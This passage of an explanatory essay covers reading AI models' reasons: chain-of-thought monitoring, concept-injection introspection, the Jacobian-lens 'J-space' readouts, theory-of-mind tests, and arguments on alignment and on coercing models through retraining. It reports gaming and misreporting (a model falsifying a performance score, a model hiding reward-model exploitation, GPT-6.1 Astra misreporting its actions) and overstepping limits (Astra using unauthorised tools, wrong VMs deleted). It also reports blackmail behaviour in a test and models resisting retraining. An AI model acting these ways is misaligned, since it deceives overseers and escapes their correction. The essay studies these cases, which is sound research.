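Models can misreport strategically, for instance when they are under threat, but most of the omissions above have simpler explanations. One is that a model writes a chain of thought to reach an answer, and that text may not inform a reader. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites a proposal to treat the text as an "externalized computational state", more like the figures someone jots down while adding up a bill than an explanation of the bill. The professor's opinion is already in the prompt, so the model can use it without repeating it.

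If this is right, chains of thought should be more faithful when the model needs them to do the task. The same paper cites two studies that found this. A model coordinating twenty steps to break into a server has to write many of them down, but a model can use a hint to a multiple-choice question without writing anything. Hint tests may therefore understate how useful chains of thought are for catching serious misbehaviour.

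The text a model writes can also come too late to be the reason for its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* mentions evidence that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. What they write after that point may contain a good argument, and so a justifying reason, but it can't contain the motivating reason.

Finally, the model may have no access to the cause of its behavior. Dehaene and Naccache cite earlier work by Anthropic in which a model described adding two numbers by carrying the one, as people learn to do at school. It had actually combined a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of the last digit. The model had learned to add and to explain addition from different evidence, and nothing in its training had required its explanation to match its method.

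An overseer doesn't always need a faithful explanation to detect misbehaviour. Monitorability is researchers' term for how well someone can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning. A chain of thought can leave out half of what caused an action and still mention a stolen password, and Young cites an argument that such unfaithful texts remain useful for monitoring. They may become less useful over time. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to monitor.

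### Can a model notice a planted thought?

A more direct approach is to ask a model about its internal state. Researchers again need to know the right answer, so they create the state themselves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments, which Anthropic first published in 2025, in which researchers inserted a concept into a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed anything.

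To find the pattern of activations that stands for a concept such as lightning, the researchers can ask the model to talk about it, record the activations just before it replies, and subtract the average for a hundred other concepts. In a separate conversation, they tell the model that they may have injected a thought, then add the pattern to its activations in some trials but not in others. In one trial, the concept was text in capital letters. Claude Opus 4.1 immediately reported noticing what seemed to be an injected thought and identified it correctly. It had not yet written anything about capitals, so it could not have guessed the concept from its own text. It also described the thought as "overly intense", which the researchers say may be an embellishment with no basis in its internal state.

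Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected an injected thought in about 20% of the trials that contained one, and almost never reported one when there was none, according to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). This makes a "yes" much more informative than a "no". If half of the trials contained an injection, nearly every "yes" would be correct, but about 44% of the "no" answers would be wrong.

Other researchers have found the effect in open-weight models. *Latent Introspection* (2026) examined the probabilities that models assigned to possible replies. These carried information about whether there had been an injection, even though the models usually denied it in their written replies. The signal weakened in the final layers, just before the models produced their words. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites a study in which a little extra training raised detection to up to 95.5%,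 with no false alarms, on concepts that the training had not included. The model correctly named 71.2% of them. Models without this extra training may therefore have more access to their internal states than their replies suggest.

It is less clear what the models have access to. *Latent Introspection* cites a finding that models can't reliably tell an injected pattern from a matching change to the text they are reading, so they may only register that something is odd. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald have investigated a similar explanation, in which the injection makes the text so far look improbable and the model infers from this that something has happened. People also infer some of their own states from outward signs, such as when they realise from their tone of voice that they are angry. But an overseer who asks why a model deleted a folder needs to know which consideration led to the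 deletion, and these experiments didn't ask the models to explain an action.

### Reading words that a model has not written

In July 2026 Anthropic published a way to look for a model's reasons without relying on what it writes. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) search a model's activations for concepts it is ready to put into words, even if it never does. They call their method the Jacobian lens, after the Jacobian, a mathematical table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly.

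Consider the activations in one of the model's middle layers at some point in a text. A small change to them passes through the remaining layers and changes the activations in the final layer, both at that point and at later ones. If *h* stands for the activations in the middle layer and *f* for those in the final layer, the researchers calculate

*J* = average of ∂*f*/∂*h*

over many positions in a thousand passages of text. Multiplying *h* by *J* estimates what the activations would typically do to the final layer. The model already has a last step that turns final activations into a score for every word or word-fragment in its vocabulary. Applying that step to the estimate produces a ranked list of words, which the researchers read.

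In a sentence about the capital of France, many different activations might make "Paris" more likely. Averaging over many passages picks out the patterns that generally make a model more likely to write a given word if the occasion arises. Any one moment involves only a few such patterns. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the activations that can be built from a small number of these patterns, usually no more than 25.

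The readouts contain words that appear in neither the prompt nor the reply. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the readout included "spider". To test whether this word affected the answer or was only a by-product, the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the pattern for "ant". Claude then answered 6 instead of 8. Across fifty prompts of this kind, replacing the unspoken intermediate step changed the answer to match in 70% of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and 54% with the smaller Haiku 4.5.

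The same method works on a model's reports of what it is thinking. When Claude was asked to think of a sport and then name it, "soccer" was at the top of the list just before it answered. When the researchers swapped in "rugby", Claude said rugby. They then divided each concept's pattern of activations into the part inside the J-space, which accounted for only 6–7% of its variance (a measure of how much the activations differ from one case to another), and the rest. Swapping the J-space part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest.

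The study of AlphaZero's concepts lacked interventions like these, which show that "spider" contributed to the answer and didn't just accompany it. In that narrow sense, the researchers had found one of the model's motivating reasons.

They also tried a version of the injected-thought experiment in which they injected nothing but made the model claim that it had detected a thought. The model was most likely to name an elephant, and "elephant" had already appeared in the readout while it was reading the question. When they injected the pattern for "lightning" there instead, the model named lightning. A model can therefore report a thought's content correctly even when it is wrong about where the thought came from.

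### Reasons that contradict the text

Another experiment resembles tests of choice blindness. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes on which people disagree, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then wrote the start of a new reply for the model, in which it chose the other option. The model argued for that option in 88% of cases, much as Johansson's participants defended the wrong photograph. However, the word "BUT", in capitals, appeared strongly in the readout right after the choice. When the reply began with a factual error instead, the model nearly always corrected itself or stopped. It seems to have registered the switch in its preferences too, but did not mention it.

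In a second case, a safety test, Claude works as an email assistant and discovers that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut Claude down that day. Sonnet 4.5 did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. In 71% of them it wrote that the situation was a test, and "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the readout before it had written anything. After the researchers removed about thirty patterns for words of this kind, the model mentioned a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

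Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, concludes that the model may have behaved well partly because it knew about the test. That seems right, though removing thirty patterns could also have disrupted other parts of its reasoning. In most runs it still refused and gave ethical reasons, such as that blackmail is wrong whatever its own situation. The experiment gives those stated reasons better support, because the model continued to act on them without the test as another reason to behave well.

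Some readouts suggest an intention that the model's text leaves out. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked it to improve a system's performance score, and the model edited the file that contained the score. When the model decided to make the edit, the readout included "realistic", presumably because the false numbers had to look plausible. As it typed them, the readout included "manipulation".

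The best way to check such readings is to use a model whose goal is known. Gurnee and colleagues examined one that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of an automatic scoring system and to hide that it was doing so. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in the readout when they asked the model ordinary questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", and never appeared for a comparison model without the hidden goal. This is encouraging for anyone trying to identify goals from a system's internals, but Gurnee and colleagues knew which words to look for. Most of the other words in the readout were unremarkable, such as "chat" and "assistant". An auditor who didn't know the goal would have had to decide that "reward" and "bias" mattered and work out how they were connected.

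### What lies outside the J-space

To find out what the J-space does, the researchers suppressed it. At each point in a text, they removed the ten strongest word patterns from a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to write. Sonnet 4.5 still wrote fluently, and it classified the sentiment of a text, answered multiple-choice questions and found facts in a passage about as well as before. But its accuracy on questions like the one about the spider fell almost to zero in the strongest version of the experiment. It also became worse at summarising, translating and writing sonnets than an unmodified Haiku 4.5.

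The model's performance on mathematics problems fell much less when it wrote out its working than when it had to answer directly. The researchers think the written steps replaced some of what the model would otherwise have kept in the J-space. This supports the idea that chains of thought are more faithful on tasks where the model needs them.

The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the model's activations. Much of the rest seems to concern grammar and other routine processing, and a pattern can make up a large share of the activations without influencing a decision, so this figure does not mean that 90% of the model's reasons are hidden. But some activity outside the J-space does guide behaviour. The researchers showed Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude said the passage was in French when asked which language it was in,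 and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked simply to continue the passage, it carried on in Spanish.

The model therefore held the information in one form that it could report and another that it used for writing. If asked why it was writing in Spanish, the altered model might have sincerely denied doing so.

### What neuroscience adds

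Dehaene and Naccache developed the theory of consciousness that inspired the work on the J-space. It holds that the brain has many specialised processes that run without awareness, and that a person becomes conscious of something when it enters a shared "workspace" that all of these processes can read. The workspace holds only a little at once, and people can report what is in it. Dehaene and Naccache call the discovery of something similar in a language model a landmark, because it gives researchers a version of the theory whose mechanism they can examine and test. They are most interested in the fact that the model's workspace developed during training without anyone designing it. This suggests to them that any system may need a workspace if it has to chain thoughts together and report on them.

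People can describe how they do long division because each step passes through the workspace, but they can't describe how they recognise a face because the details of that process never do. Dehaene and Naccache think the J-space probably has the same limitation, though they say the evidence is still insufficient. If they are right, the limits of a model's self-knowledge resemble ours for similar reasons.

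They proposed further tests, and Anthropic ran some of them. In one, Claude read about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and had to name a country other than the one described. When the researchers removed "France" from the earlier layers of the J-space, Claude wrongly named France about five times as often. The same change hardly affected its ability to name France when asked to. An unspoken concept can therefore stop a model from doing something as well as prompt it to act.

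Dehaene and Naccache are more cautious about other parallels. In the brain, signals circulate and keep a thought active. In a language model, they pass through the layers once for each new word, although the model can then read what it has written. The model also has no body, and a conversation leaves no lasting change in its parameters. This last difference affects what it can report about its reasons. Within a conversation, a model can draw on internal representations from much earlier in the text more reliably than a person can remember a thought from ten minutes ago. But if someone asks in a new conversation why it deleted a folder last week, it has only the written record it is given, if any. Any reason it offers is an interpretation of that record, as it would be if another program had deleted the folder.

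None of this establishes that Claude feels anything. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on that question, while Dehaene and Naccache expect it to disappear once scientists understand how the brain processes conscious information. To read a model's reasons, it is enough that the model can report certain representations and that these affect what it does.

Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's experiments on its own models, and the company invited the two neuroscientists to comment and discussed drafts with them. But Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the internals of language models, independently reproduced some of the findings in an open-weight model, according to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026).

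### Can a goal stay out of reach?

Researchers can now read some of a model's unspoken reasons, mainly those that involve a familiar concept with a short name and that the model uses in a step of deliberate reasoning. Even then, they get only a list of words and have to guess how to combine them. That is easy with "spider", "legs" and "eight", but it was not easy with "kill" and "humans" in Chalmers's example.

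A concept with no human name is harder still. The lens can only return items from the model's vocabulary, so the factor behind the unexplained deaths might appear as "pollution", or as a few words with no obvious connection. Gurnee and colleagues sometimes get lists they can't interpret. They don't know whether these are noise, concepts that need more than one word, or something meaningful they have failed to recognise.

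The lens's most important gap, for anyone trying to identify a model's goals, is that it misses habits. When Claude continues a passage with lines of a fixed width, it keeps count of the characters and breaks each line in about the right place, but no number appears in the lens's readout. Replacing any count in the forties with one in the sixties doesn't move the line break, although the same replacement changes Claude's answer when asked how long the line is. Keeping to the width is a small goal, because Claude's behaviour is reliably organised to achieve it, and Claude pursues it without using any representation that the lens can find.

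More worrying goals might work the same way. Gurnee and colleagues warn that training could reinforce a harmful behaviour until it became automatic and bypassed the J-space. If GPT-5.6 reads instructions permissively out of habit, it may never represent anything like "this is probably allowed" before it acts, and neither its chain of thought nor the lens would reveal the assumption.

A model can't always act from habit, though. If it can't find the machines it was supposed to delete, it has to work out what to do instead, and the experiments suggest that this sort of reasoning usually does pass through the J-space. An overseer would probably learn the most about the model's goals by reading its activations while it is choosing a new plan. She would learn much less from the activations of a program that clears the destination folder before every rename. That program meets no obstacle on its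 way to deleting the photographs, so there may be no such reasoning to read. She would learn more by giving it a few folders with different contents and watching what happens to them.

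## Do AI systems understand what people want and why?

A program that tidies a user's desktop has to consider what she believes as well as what she wants. She may agree to delete a folder because she thinks it holds only old receipts, when it also holds her tax return. Her agreement doesn't mean she wants to lose the tax return. Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs and goals to others theory of mind. They have tested it in children for about forty years, and more recently in language models.

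### Questions about other minds

The standard test is the false-belief task. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. To predict correctly where Sally will look when she comes back, a child has to go by what Sally believes rather than where the marble is. Most children under about four say that she will look in the box.

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) tested how well several models and 1,907 people could infer what others think and intend. OpenAI's GPT-4 did as well as people, or better, on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. It did worse at recognising a faux pas, as when a guest calls the curtains horrible without knowing that her host has just bought them. This was because GPT-4 was cautious and tended to reply that it couldn't tell from the story whether the guest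 knew. When the researchers asked which was more likely, it answered correctly.

Versions of the Sally story appear in many textbooks, so a model could pass the test by remembering the answer. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, checked for this by changing small details. In one well-known story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she believes it contains chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still answered that Sam believed it contained chocolate.

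A different kind of test checks whether a model uses what it has inferred. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests models with short stories. In one, Mary picks up a tube of crisps in a supermarket and walks to the checkout. The crisps are mouldy. GPT-4o nearly always answered correctly when asked whether the character knew about the problem. But it was right only 49.5% of the time when asked what the character would do next, and only 15.3% of the time when asked whether the character's behaviour was reasonable. Reminding the model of its earlier answer and prompting it to think about what the character knew raised these figures to 93.5% and 94.7%.

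GPT-4o could therefore work out what Mary knew, but often didn't use this unless something in the prompt drew attention to it. An agent with the same weakness might correctly say, when asked, that its user wants to keep her unsaved work, but close the program without saving when nothing prompts it to consider this. She would lose her work even though the agent, unlike a confidence trickster, was not indifferent to her.

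*The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) tests models in a game where one player gives hints that a teammate should be able to decode but an eavesdropping opponent should not. The models played worse than people. On classic psychological tests adapted to the game, newer models trained to reason at length did worse than older ones. Developers have since replaced all the models in these four studies, so the scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do. The difference between answering questions and acting is still a good reason to test agents while they work, not only by questioning them.

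### Vague requests

Users often leave out what matters most because it seems obvious to them or feels awkward to say. Xuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Veil*, tested how well language models cope with a speaker who is hard to understand. They had pairs of models act out 720 social scenes as characters with private goals. In a quarter of the scenes, both characters spoke normally. In the rest, the researchers told one model to speak vaguely, to use an indirect style from another culture, or to express strong emotion in place of information. An indirect speaker might say "We'll think about it" and mean no. The other model, the listener, received no special instructions. GPT-4o scored each conversation.

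These are the scores with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the listener:

| How the other character spoke | Listener's success at its own goal (0 to 10) | Mutual understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Normally | 7.60 | 4.56 |
| Vaguely | 5.61 | 1.76 |
| In an indirect cultural style | 5.35 | 2.41 |
| Emotionally | 5.25 | 2.03 |

Across the four models that played the listener, vagueness reduced mutual understanding by 58% but success by only about 25%. An agent can sometimes get what it wants from another without understanding it, for instance by pressing its request until the other gives in. A developer who measured only completed tasks would therefore miss much of the loss in understanding.

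Xuan and colleagues also told listeners to ask clarifying questions and to repeat back what they had understood. This made little difference, and training them on successful conversations brought only limited improvement. But the speakers were told to obstruct understanding, in some cases by refusing to confirm what they meant, so even a good question might have gone unanswered. Most users, by contrast, want the program to understand them and will answer its questions.

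Human raters agreed fairly closely with GPT-4o's scores, which suggests that the conversations went as badly as GPT-4o rated them. But both characters were language models, and all the listeners were small ones, so the study is better evidence about how misunderstandings arise between software agents than about how well the best current systems understand people.

### Does knowing what people value make AI safer?

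Some of the first people to warn about advanced AI, including researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used stories about wishes to explain why it is hard to give a machine the right goal. In *Fantasia*, for example, Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron, and it keeps fetching water until the room floods. Modern language models rarely make this kind of mistake, and would stop when the cauldron was full.

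Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, contends that this should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic. He does not accuse them of having thought that AI would fail to understand human values. His argument depends on separating three achievements that are easy to confuse:

- The system understands what people value.
- People have an explicit function, which they can consult, that says how good or bad any outcome is.
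- The system cares about bringing good outcomes about.

A system that understands human values won't necessarily reveal them, because it could lie or say nothing. MIRI called the problem of getting a system to provide an accurate account of those values the value identification problem and, by Barnett's account, expected it to be hard. MIRI researcher Nate Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". But GPT-4 gave sensible answers to moral questions when people simply asked. Barnett expected that people could soon ask a later model about any outcome and get a judgement about as good as an average person's. He accepted that this wouldn't solve the separate problem of making a system care about human values.

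In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's best-known researcher, described someone who wishes for his mother to be far away from a burning building. The wish comes true in a way that doesn't save her. Yudkowsky later added a note to correct what he saw as a misrepresentation. He wrote that his point was that human values are complex, which makes it harder to get a system to want the right thing. He had never claimed, he wrote, that a superintelligence would struggle to understand or predict those values.

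Barnett seems to be right about the history, with a qualification. MIRI's 2017 research agenda, which he quotes, warned that a system smart enough to work out the intended goals must also be built to pursue them. It compared such a system with people who know what sex evolved for and use contraception anyway. So MIRI did not invent the distinction between knowing what people want and caring about it as a later excuse. But the agenda also called it "implausible if not impossible" to write down everything an operator intends, even for simple tasks, so MIRI also worried about specifying goals. It recommended having machines learn people's intentions from data, and developers have since done something similar.

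His proposed function depends more on caring than he suggests. If a person asks a model whether an outcome is bad, the answer is useful only if the model tends to answer truthfully. It was reasonable to assume this of GPT-4 in most conversations, but it would be unwise to assume it of a system that could gain from misleading her. She could ask an older, weaker model instead, but the stronger system might then find a plan that the weaker one rated highly only because it couldn't work out what the plan would do.

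Yudkowsky's reply shows that knowing human values isn't enough to make a system safe, but not that a system trained on human writing, and then rewarded for doing what people want, is unlikely to care about those values. Knowing and caring are harder to separate in a language model than in a person who has read about a foreign religion, because the training that teaches the model what users want also makes it act accordingly, at least in situations like those in training.

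*If AIs are trained on human data*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, responds to this point. It grants that human data makes an AI system more likely to care about human concepts, but denies that this helps much. It compares this to monkeys at typewriters, which are far more likely to produce the first act of *Hamlet* than all of Shakespeare but will still fail. The page says that many internal forces drive an AI system, and that human concepts might influence some of them without the system wanting what people mean by "kindness". The comparison assumes that a system has to care in almost exactly the right way, as a monkey has to hit almost exactly the right keys, but the main dispute is whether caring in roughly the right way would be good enough.

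The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, criticises this part of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* He argues that AI systems that follow instructions can be safe even if their motives are somewhat alien. His example is a system that has the concept of "schmonesty", which largely overlaps with honesty but differs in unusual cases. Such a system may behave honestly wherever this matters in practice, especially if it isn't trying to be as schmonest as possible, which would push it towards the cases where the two concepts differ. Yudkowsky and Soares are thinking of a superintelligence that would encounter many such cases as it reshaped the world to fit its goals. Much of their disagreement with Carlsmith is therefore about how powerful and independent the system will be, not how well it understands people.

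Language models have made less plausible the old scenario in which a machine causes a disaster because nobody managed to tell it what people value. They have cast much less doubt on the scenario in which a machine knows what people value but acts differently. Barnett restated his claim a year later, saying that language models usually do what users mean. That describes GPT-5.6's handling of tasks better than its handling of restrictions. When it deleted the wrong virtual machines, it interpreted the request broadly and the restrictions literally.

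### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation, or for how it told users what it had done (summarised in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

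Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe. The model had also become better at avoiding "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is finished. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and letting it push through obstacles.

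The model could have failed in this way because it misunderstood its user. A user who says "get this working" may or may not be permitting it to use an outside service, and the model may have guessed wrongly. Or it could have known that she hadn't given permission and disregarded that. The third possibility resembles GPT-4o's trouble with Mary and the crisps. The model might have been able to say what the user had authorised, if asked, but training had taught it to get past obstacles and nothing prompted it to consider the question.

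The news reports don't establish which of the three causes was responsible. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* gives the best evidence for disregard, reporting that the model "wasn't honest" with testers about which actions it had taken. People who hide what they did usually know that someone would object. But a model can also give an inaccurate report because it is wrong about its own behaviour. Engadget also mentions poor results on tests of following instructions, which could have any of the three causes. OpenAI had not yet investigated the root cause.

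OpenAI could test for misreading by showing the model the same instructions in a fresh conversation and asking which actions the user had authorised. If it answered wrongly, it had probably misread the user. If it consistently answered correctly but had still overstepped, OpenAI could remind it of that answer before it acted. If the model then stayed within its limits, it had probably just failed to apply what it understood, but overstepping despite the reminder would be much more worrying.

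The cause affects which fixes would work. Clearer instructions help when the model misreads what users want, and a reminder or a required check helps when it knows what they want but doesn't apply that knowledge. Neither would do much if the model disregards what they want. OpenAI plans to use reinforcement learning that rewards the right behaviour, which could reduce all three problems. But if the model was disregarding its users, this training might also teach it to overstep only when it expected nobody to notice.

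### When there is no settled view to understand

In the examples so far, the user had a definite view about what the system may do, even if she didn't state it, but on some questions people have no definite view. Carlsmith gives the example of using pigs in medical experiments. Our moral practices developed around more familiar cases, and there may be no single correct way to extend them to this one. Many people would still care how an AI system extended them and want it to reason in a way they could accept as their own.

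Carlsmith argues in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that AI systems will often have to do philosophy, because they will keep meeting situations that neither their training nor our habits cover. He says a system must be good at the kind of philosophy that people would endorse on reflection, and must be disposed to do that kind rather than another. Like Yudkowsky, he expects very advanced systems to be good at it, and worries more about whether they will be disposed to do it.

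Even the ability to predict what people would conclude about pigs differs from knowing which files someone wants to keep, because the system has to decide whom to count and how long they get to think. Carlsmith acknowledges that different people might extend the same values differently, and that no experiment in ethics can show who is right. If the answer depends on which arguments people hear first, a system that predicts human judgement perfectly would still have to choose an order, and so would help create the view it was supposed to discover.

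Carlsmith doesn't conclude that developers must solve ethics before they build advanced AI. People often make philosophical mistakes without ending civilisation, and it takes no subtle theory to see that an AI system shouldn't kill everyone or lie about its motives. An unsure system could often ask people what they want. He makes an exception for manipulation, because a system that misjudges what counts as manipulation could also change the judgement people would use to correct it.

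Asking people what they want is less simple when they are still making up their minds. In *What Do You Mean?*, Habibi, Ha and colleagues (2025) studied 36 people as they discussed with an AI agent what certain words meant to them. In one scripted conversation, each participant had to suggest a "good activity" for a friend's last day in San Francisco. The agent first led participants to accept that "good" meant thrilling and asked for their own definition. Then it mentioned that the friend was a keen amateur baker and that a local bakery was offering a sourdough class. Participants changed their definitions in response to such suggestions, especially when the agent described a social situation.

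The study shows that a person's answer can depend on what the system has already told her, but not that the agent misled anyone. The researchers had designed the conversation to make people reconsider, and learning that a friend loves baking is a good reason to do so. A system that asked about pigs after describing the patients an experiment might save could likewise get a different answer from one that described the pigs first, and both could truthfully report that they had asked.

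### What the ants could not ask for

An AI system might also have options that people couldn't think of, and so couldn't have a view about. Nobody can give an example of such an option, so in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* the computer scientist Conitzer imagines that ants have somehow made humans serve them. He assumes that the attempt has worked, in the sense that the humans do what the ants want by the ants' own concepts, and then asks how well the ants fare. He tells the story through seven short memoirs by the humans.

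In the first memoir, people build bridges for their ant colony and spear anteaters. When ants start dying for no obvious reason, the people keep building bridges. They have never studied disease because their work for the ants never required it. In the second, people have more freedom and a drive to kill anteaters, so they farm anteaters and release them next to colonies so they can enjoy spearing them. The ants would be better off without humans, but nobody can explain this to the ants because they have no concept of a farm.

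The next three memoirs describe safer arrangements. In one, people study the world in their spare time and identify the fungus that is killing the ants, but still do only their old jobs. In another, they may only give information. They can tell the ants where to find food but can't explain infection to them. In the third, they may act on what they know as long as the ants would recognise the action. They lead infected ants away from the colony but aren't allowed to develop an antifungal drug, and many colonies die.

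Removing that restriction creates other problems. In the sixth memoir, people may do anything except alter the ants' way of life, so they fill other planets with laboratories to protect a single species on Earth. The ants might have liked to live on those planets, even in slightly different ant hills, but this arrangement prevents it. In the last memoir, a council tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood what people understand. It decides that some would like to travel at close to the speed of light so they could watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts there is a fact about what the ants would want, because creatures that could understand the offer would no longer be much like ants.

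The fungus closely matches the unexplained deaths in the imaginary town, but the people there, unlike the ants, can ask for something without having a concept of it. An official can tell an AI system to find out what is killing people and stop it, whatever it is, and to avoid irreversible steps without permission. General words such as "cause", "harm" and "whatever it is" let people refer to things they have never imagined. The official can also check whether deaths fall.

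People could therefore ask for more than the comparison with ants suggests, but the problem remains. A general request leaves the system, rather than the official, to decide what counts as harm in situations she has never considered. If the system must also get her approval for each plan, it has to describe the plan in terms she knows. The best plan may be impossible to describe that way, so she would lose options that she can't understand.

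Conitzer recognises that future AI might be only somewhat more intelligent than people, rather than as far beyond them as people are beyond ants, so that people could follow its plans with enough effort and help. He finds this hard to believe, partly because physicists still lack an intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century. But the example can also support a more hopeful view, since physicists and engineers use the theory successfully without that intuition and can tell when a device built on it doesn't work. Conitzer finds it more plausible that a system would far exceed people in speed or engineering but not in every kind of understanding. Many existing alignment methods could still be useful for such a system.

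Conitzer and Carlsmith nearly agree on what to do. Carlsmith wants developers to start with AI systems that follow instructions and don't need to match human values exactly, then use them to help with the harder questions. Conitzer suggests that AI short of superhuman ability, or a long period of reflection, might help, provided that developers avoid a race. Both proposals give people time to acquire new concepts before they have to make decisions that depend on those concepts.

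## How does unequal power affect honesty and coercion?

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and planned to retrain it after the company's tests showed that the model overstepped its limits. The model has no comparable power over OpenAI's staff. Developers can change a model's parameters, copy it, read its internal activations, run it through the same conversation repeatedly and shut it down. Most users can't do any of this. Davidov could close the program that deleted his photographs, but he couldn't look inside it or alter it.

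AI systems also read and write far faster than people and know something about nearly every subject. An agent that handles a company's email may know more about the staff than their manager does. With these advantages, a system can influence people without any control over their brains.

Unequal power affects how well humans and AI systems can understand each other, because each side learns about the other mostly from its words and actions. If one side can punish answers it dislikes, it will tend to hear the answers it wants, whether or not they are true.

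### "Comply, or we will retrain you"

Coercion means getting someone to act by threatening to make them worse off than some baseline if they refuse. Most modern accounts build on a 1969 essay by the philosopher Robert Nozick, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* simplifies. In that version, the coercer wants to stop someone from doing something, so he tells her, credibly, that if she does it he will bring about a consequence that would make her prefer not to. She then holds back, partly to make that consequence less likely. Nozick meant the account to also cover threats that make someone act.

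Threats can be hard to tell from offers. A robber who says "your money or your life" proposes to make his victim worse off than she normally would be if she refuses. A drug company could use the same words to sell a cure, but a patient who refused would be no worse off than before. Nozick compared proposals with the normal or expected course of events, but "expected" can mean either what usually happens or what ought to happen. He imagined a slave owner who regularly beats a slave and one day proposes to spare him if he performs some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, because nobody should beat him at all.

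The statement "Comply, or we will retrain you" is ambiguous in the same way. Suppose the model reliably acts to avoid retraining, so that retraining counts as bad for it.

| Baseline | Situation | Is it a threat? |
|---|---|---|
| What usually happens | The developer retrains all its models every month anyway | No, it is an offer to spare this one |
| What usually happens | The developer leaves its released models alone | Yes |
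| What ought to happen | The developer is entitled to retrain its models | No, it is like telling an employee to do her job or lose it |
| What ought to happen | The model has a claim to keep its present goals | Yes |

When the two baselines disagree, Nozick uses the one that the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer not to be beaten, so the owner's proposal counts as a threat. This rule works badly for models because a developer can change what a model prefers. If the developer first used the same power that raised the concern about coercion to train the model to welcome monthly retraining, the rule would no longer count the proposal as a threat.

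Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book is the starting point for much later work, holds that a proposal is coercive if refusing would leave the recipient worse off than she ought to be and she has no reasonable choice but to give in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* add that he allowed "worse off" to be measured against other baselines for other purposes, but needed a moral one to decide when coercion is wrongful. Kiener's *Coercion* illustrates the second condition, that she has no reasonable choice. Someone may be entitled to damage a car to save her arm, but not to kill a person to save her flowers. Similarly, threatening a model with retraining unless it helped with a murder would hardly entitle it to help.

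David Zimmerman thinks that offers can coerce too. He considers a destitute woman on an island whose only prospective employer offers her a pittance. If the employer has also stopped her from building a boat to leave, Zimmerman compares the offer with what she could have had on the mainland and finds it coercive. Similarly, a developer who offers to keep running a model if it complies may also prevent it from copying itself to other computers. But the islander could have managed without her employer. The developer created the model and gave it its goals, so it is hard to say what situation the model would be in if the developer had never interfered.

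Developers rarely need to threaten a model, because they can retrain it. Kiener separates coercion by threats, which works through the victim's choice, from coercion by force, such as pushing or imprisoning someone. Retraining is closer to force because it changes what the model does without persuading it of anything. A threat to retrain is also unusually credible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Coercion* points out that carrying out a threat after the victim has defied it is typically futile, unless the coercer gains something else, such as a reputation. A developer who retrains a model that refuses gains a more compliant model.

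### Can anyone coerce a language model?

Nobody knows whether current AI systems have interests that matter morally, but some accounts of coercion could apply to them anyway. Kiener reports that, in Anderson's *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, one party can coerce another because it has much more power, which it uses "to constrain or alter the latter's possibilities for action". A developer has that sort of power over a model whether or not the model feels anything. Nozick's conditions don't mention feelings either. They require that the target finds the threat credible and acts partly to avoid the consequence. A system with goals might meet them, but showing that it complied for that reason would be as hard as establishing any other motivating reason.

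The argument that AI models can't be coerced starts from the idea that a threat has to make its target worse off. A person who puts a barrier in front of a robot vacuum cleaner doesn't coerce it, because turning back is no loss to the machine. On this view, a model that avoids retraining is more complicated but no different in this respect. If it has no interests, retraining can't leave it worse off than it ought to be, so Wertheimer's test doesn't apply.

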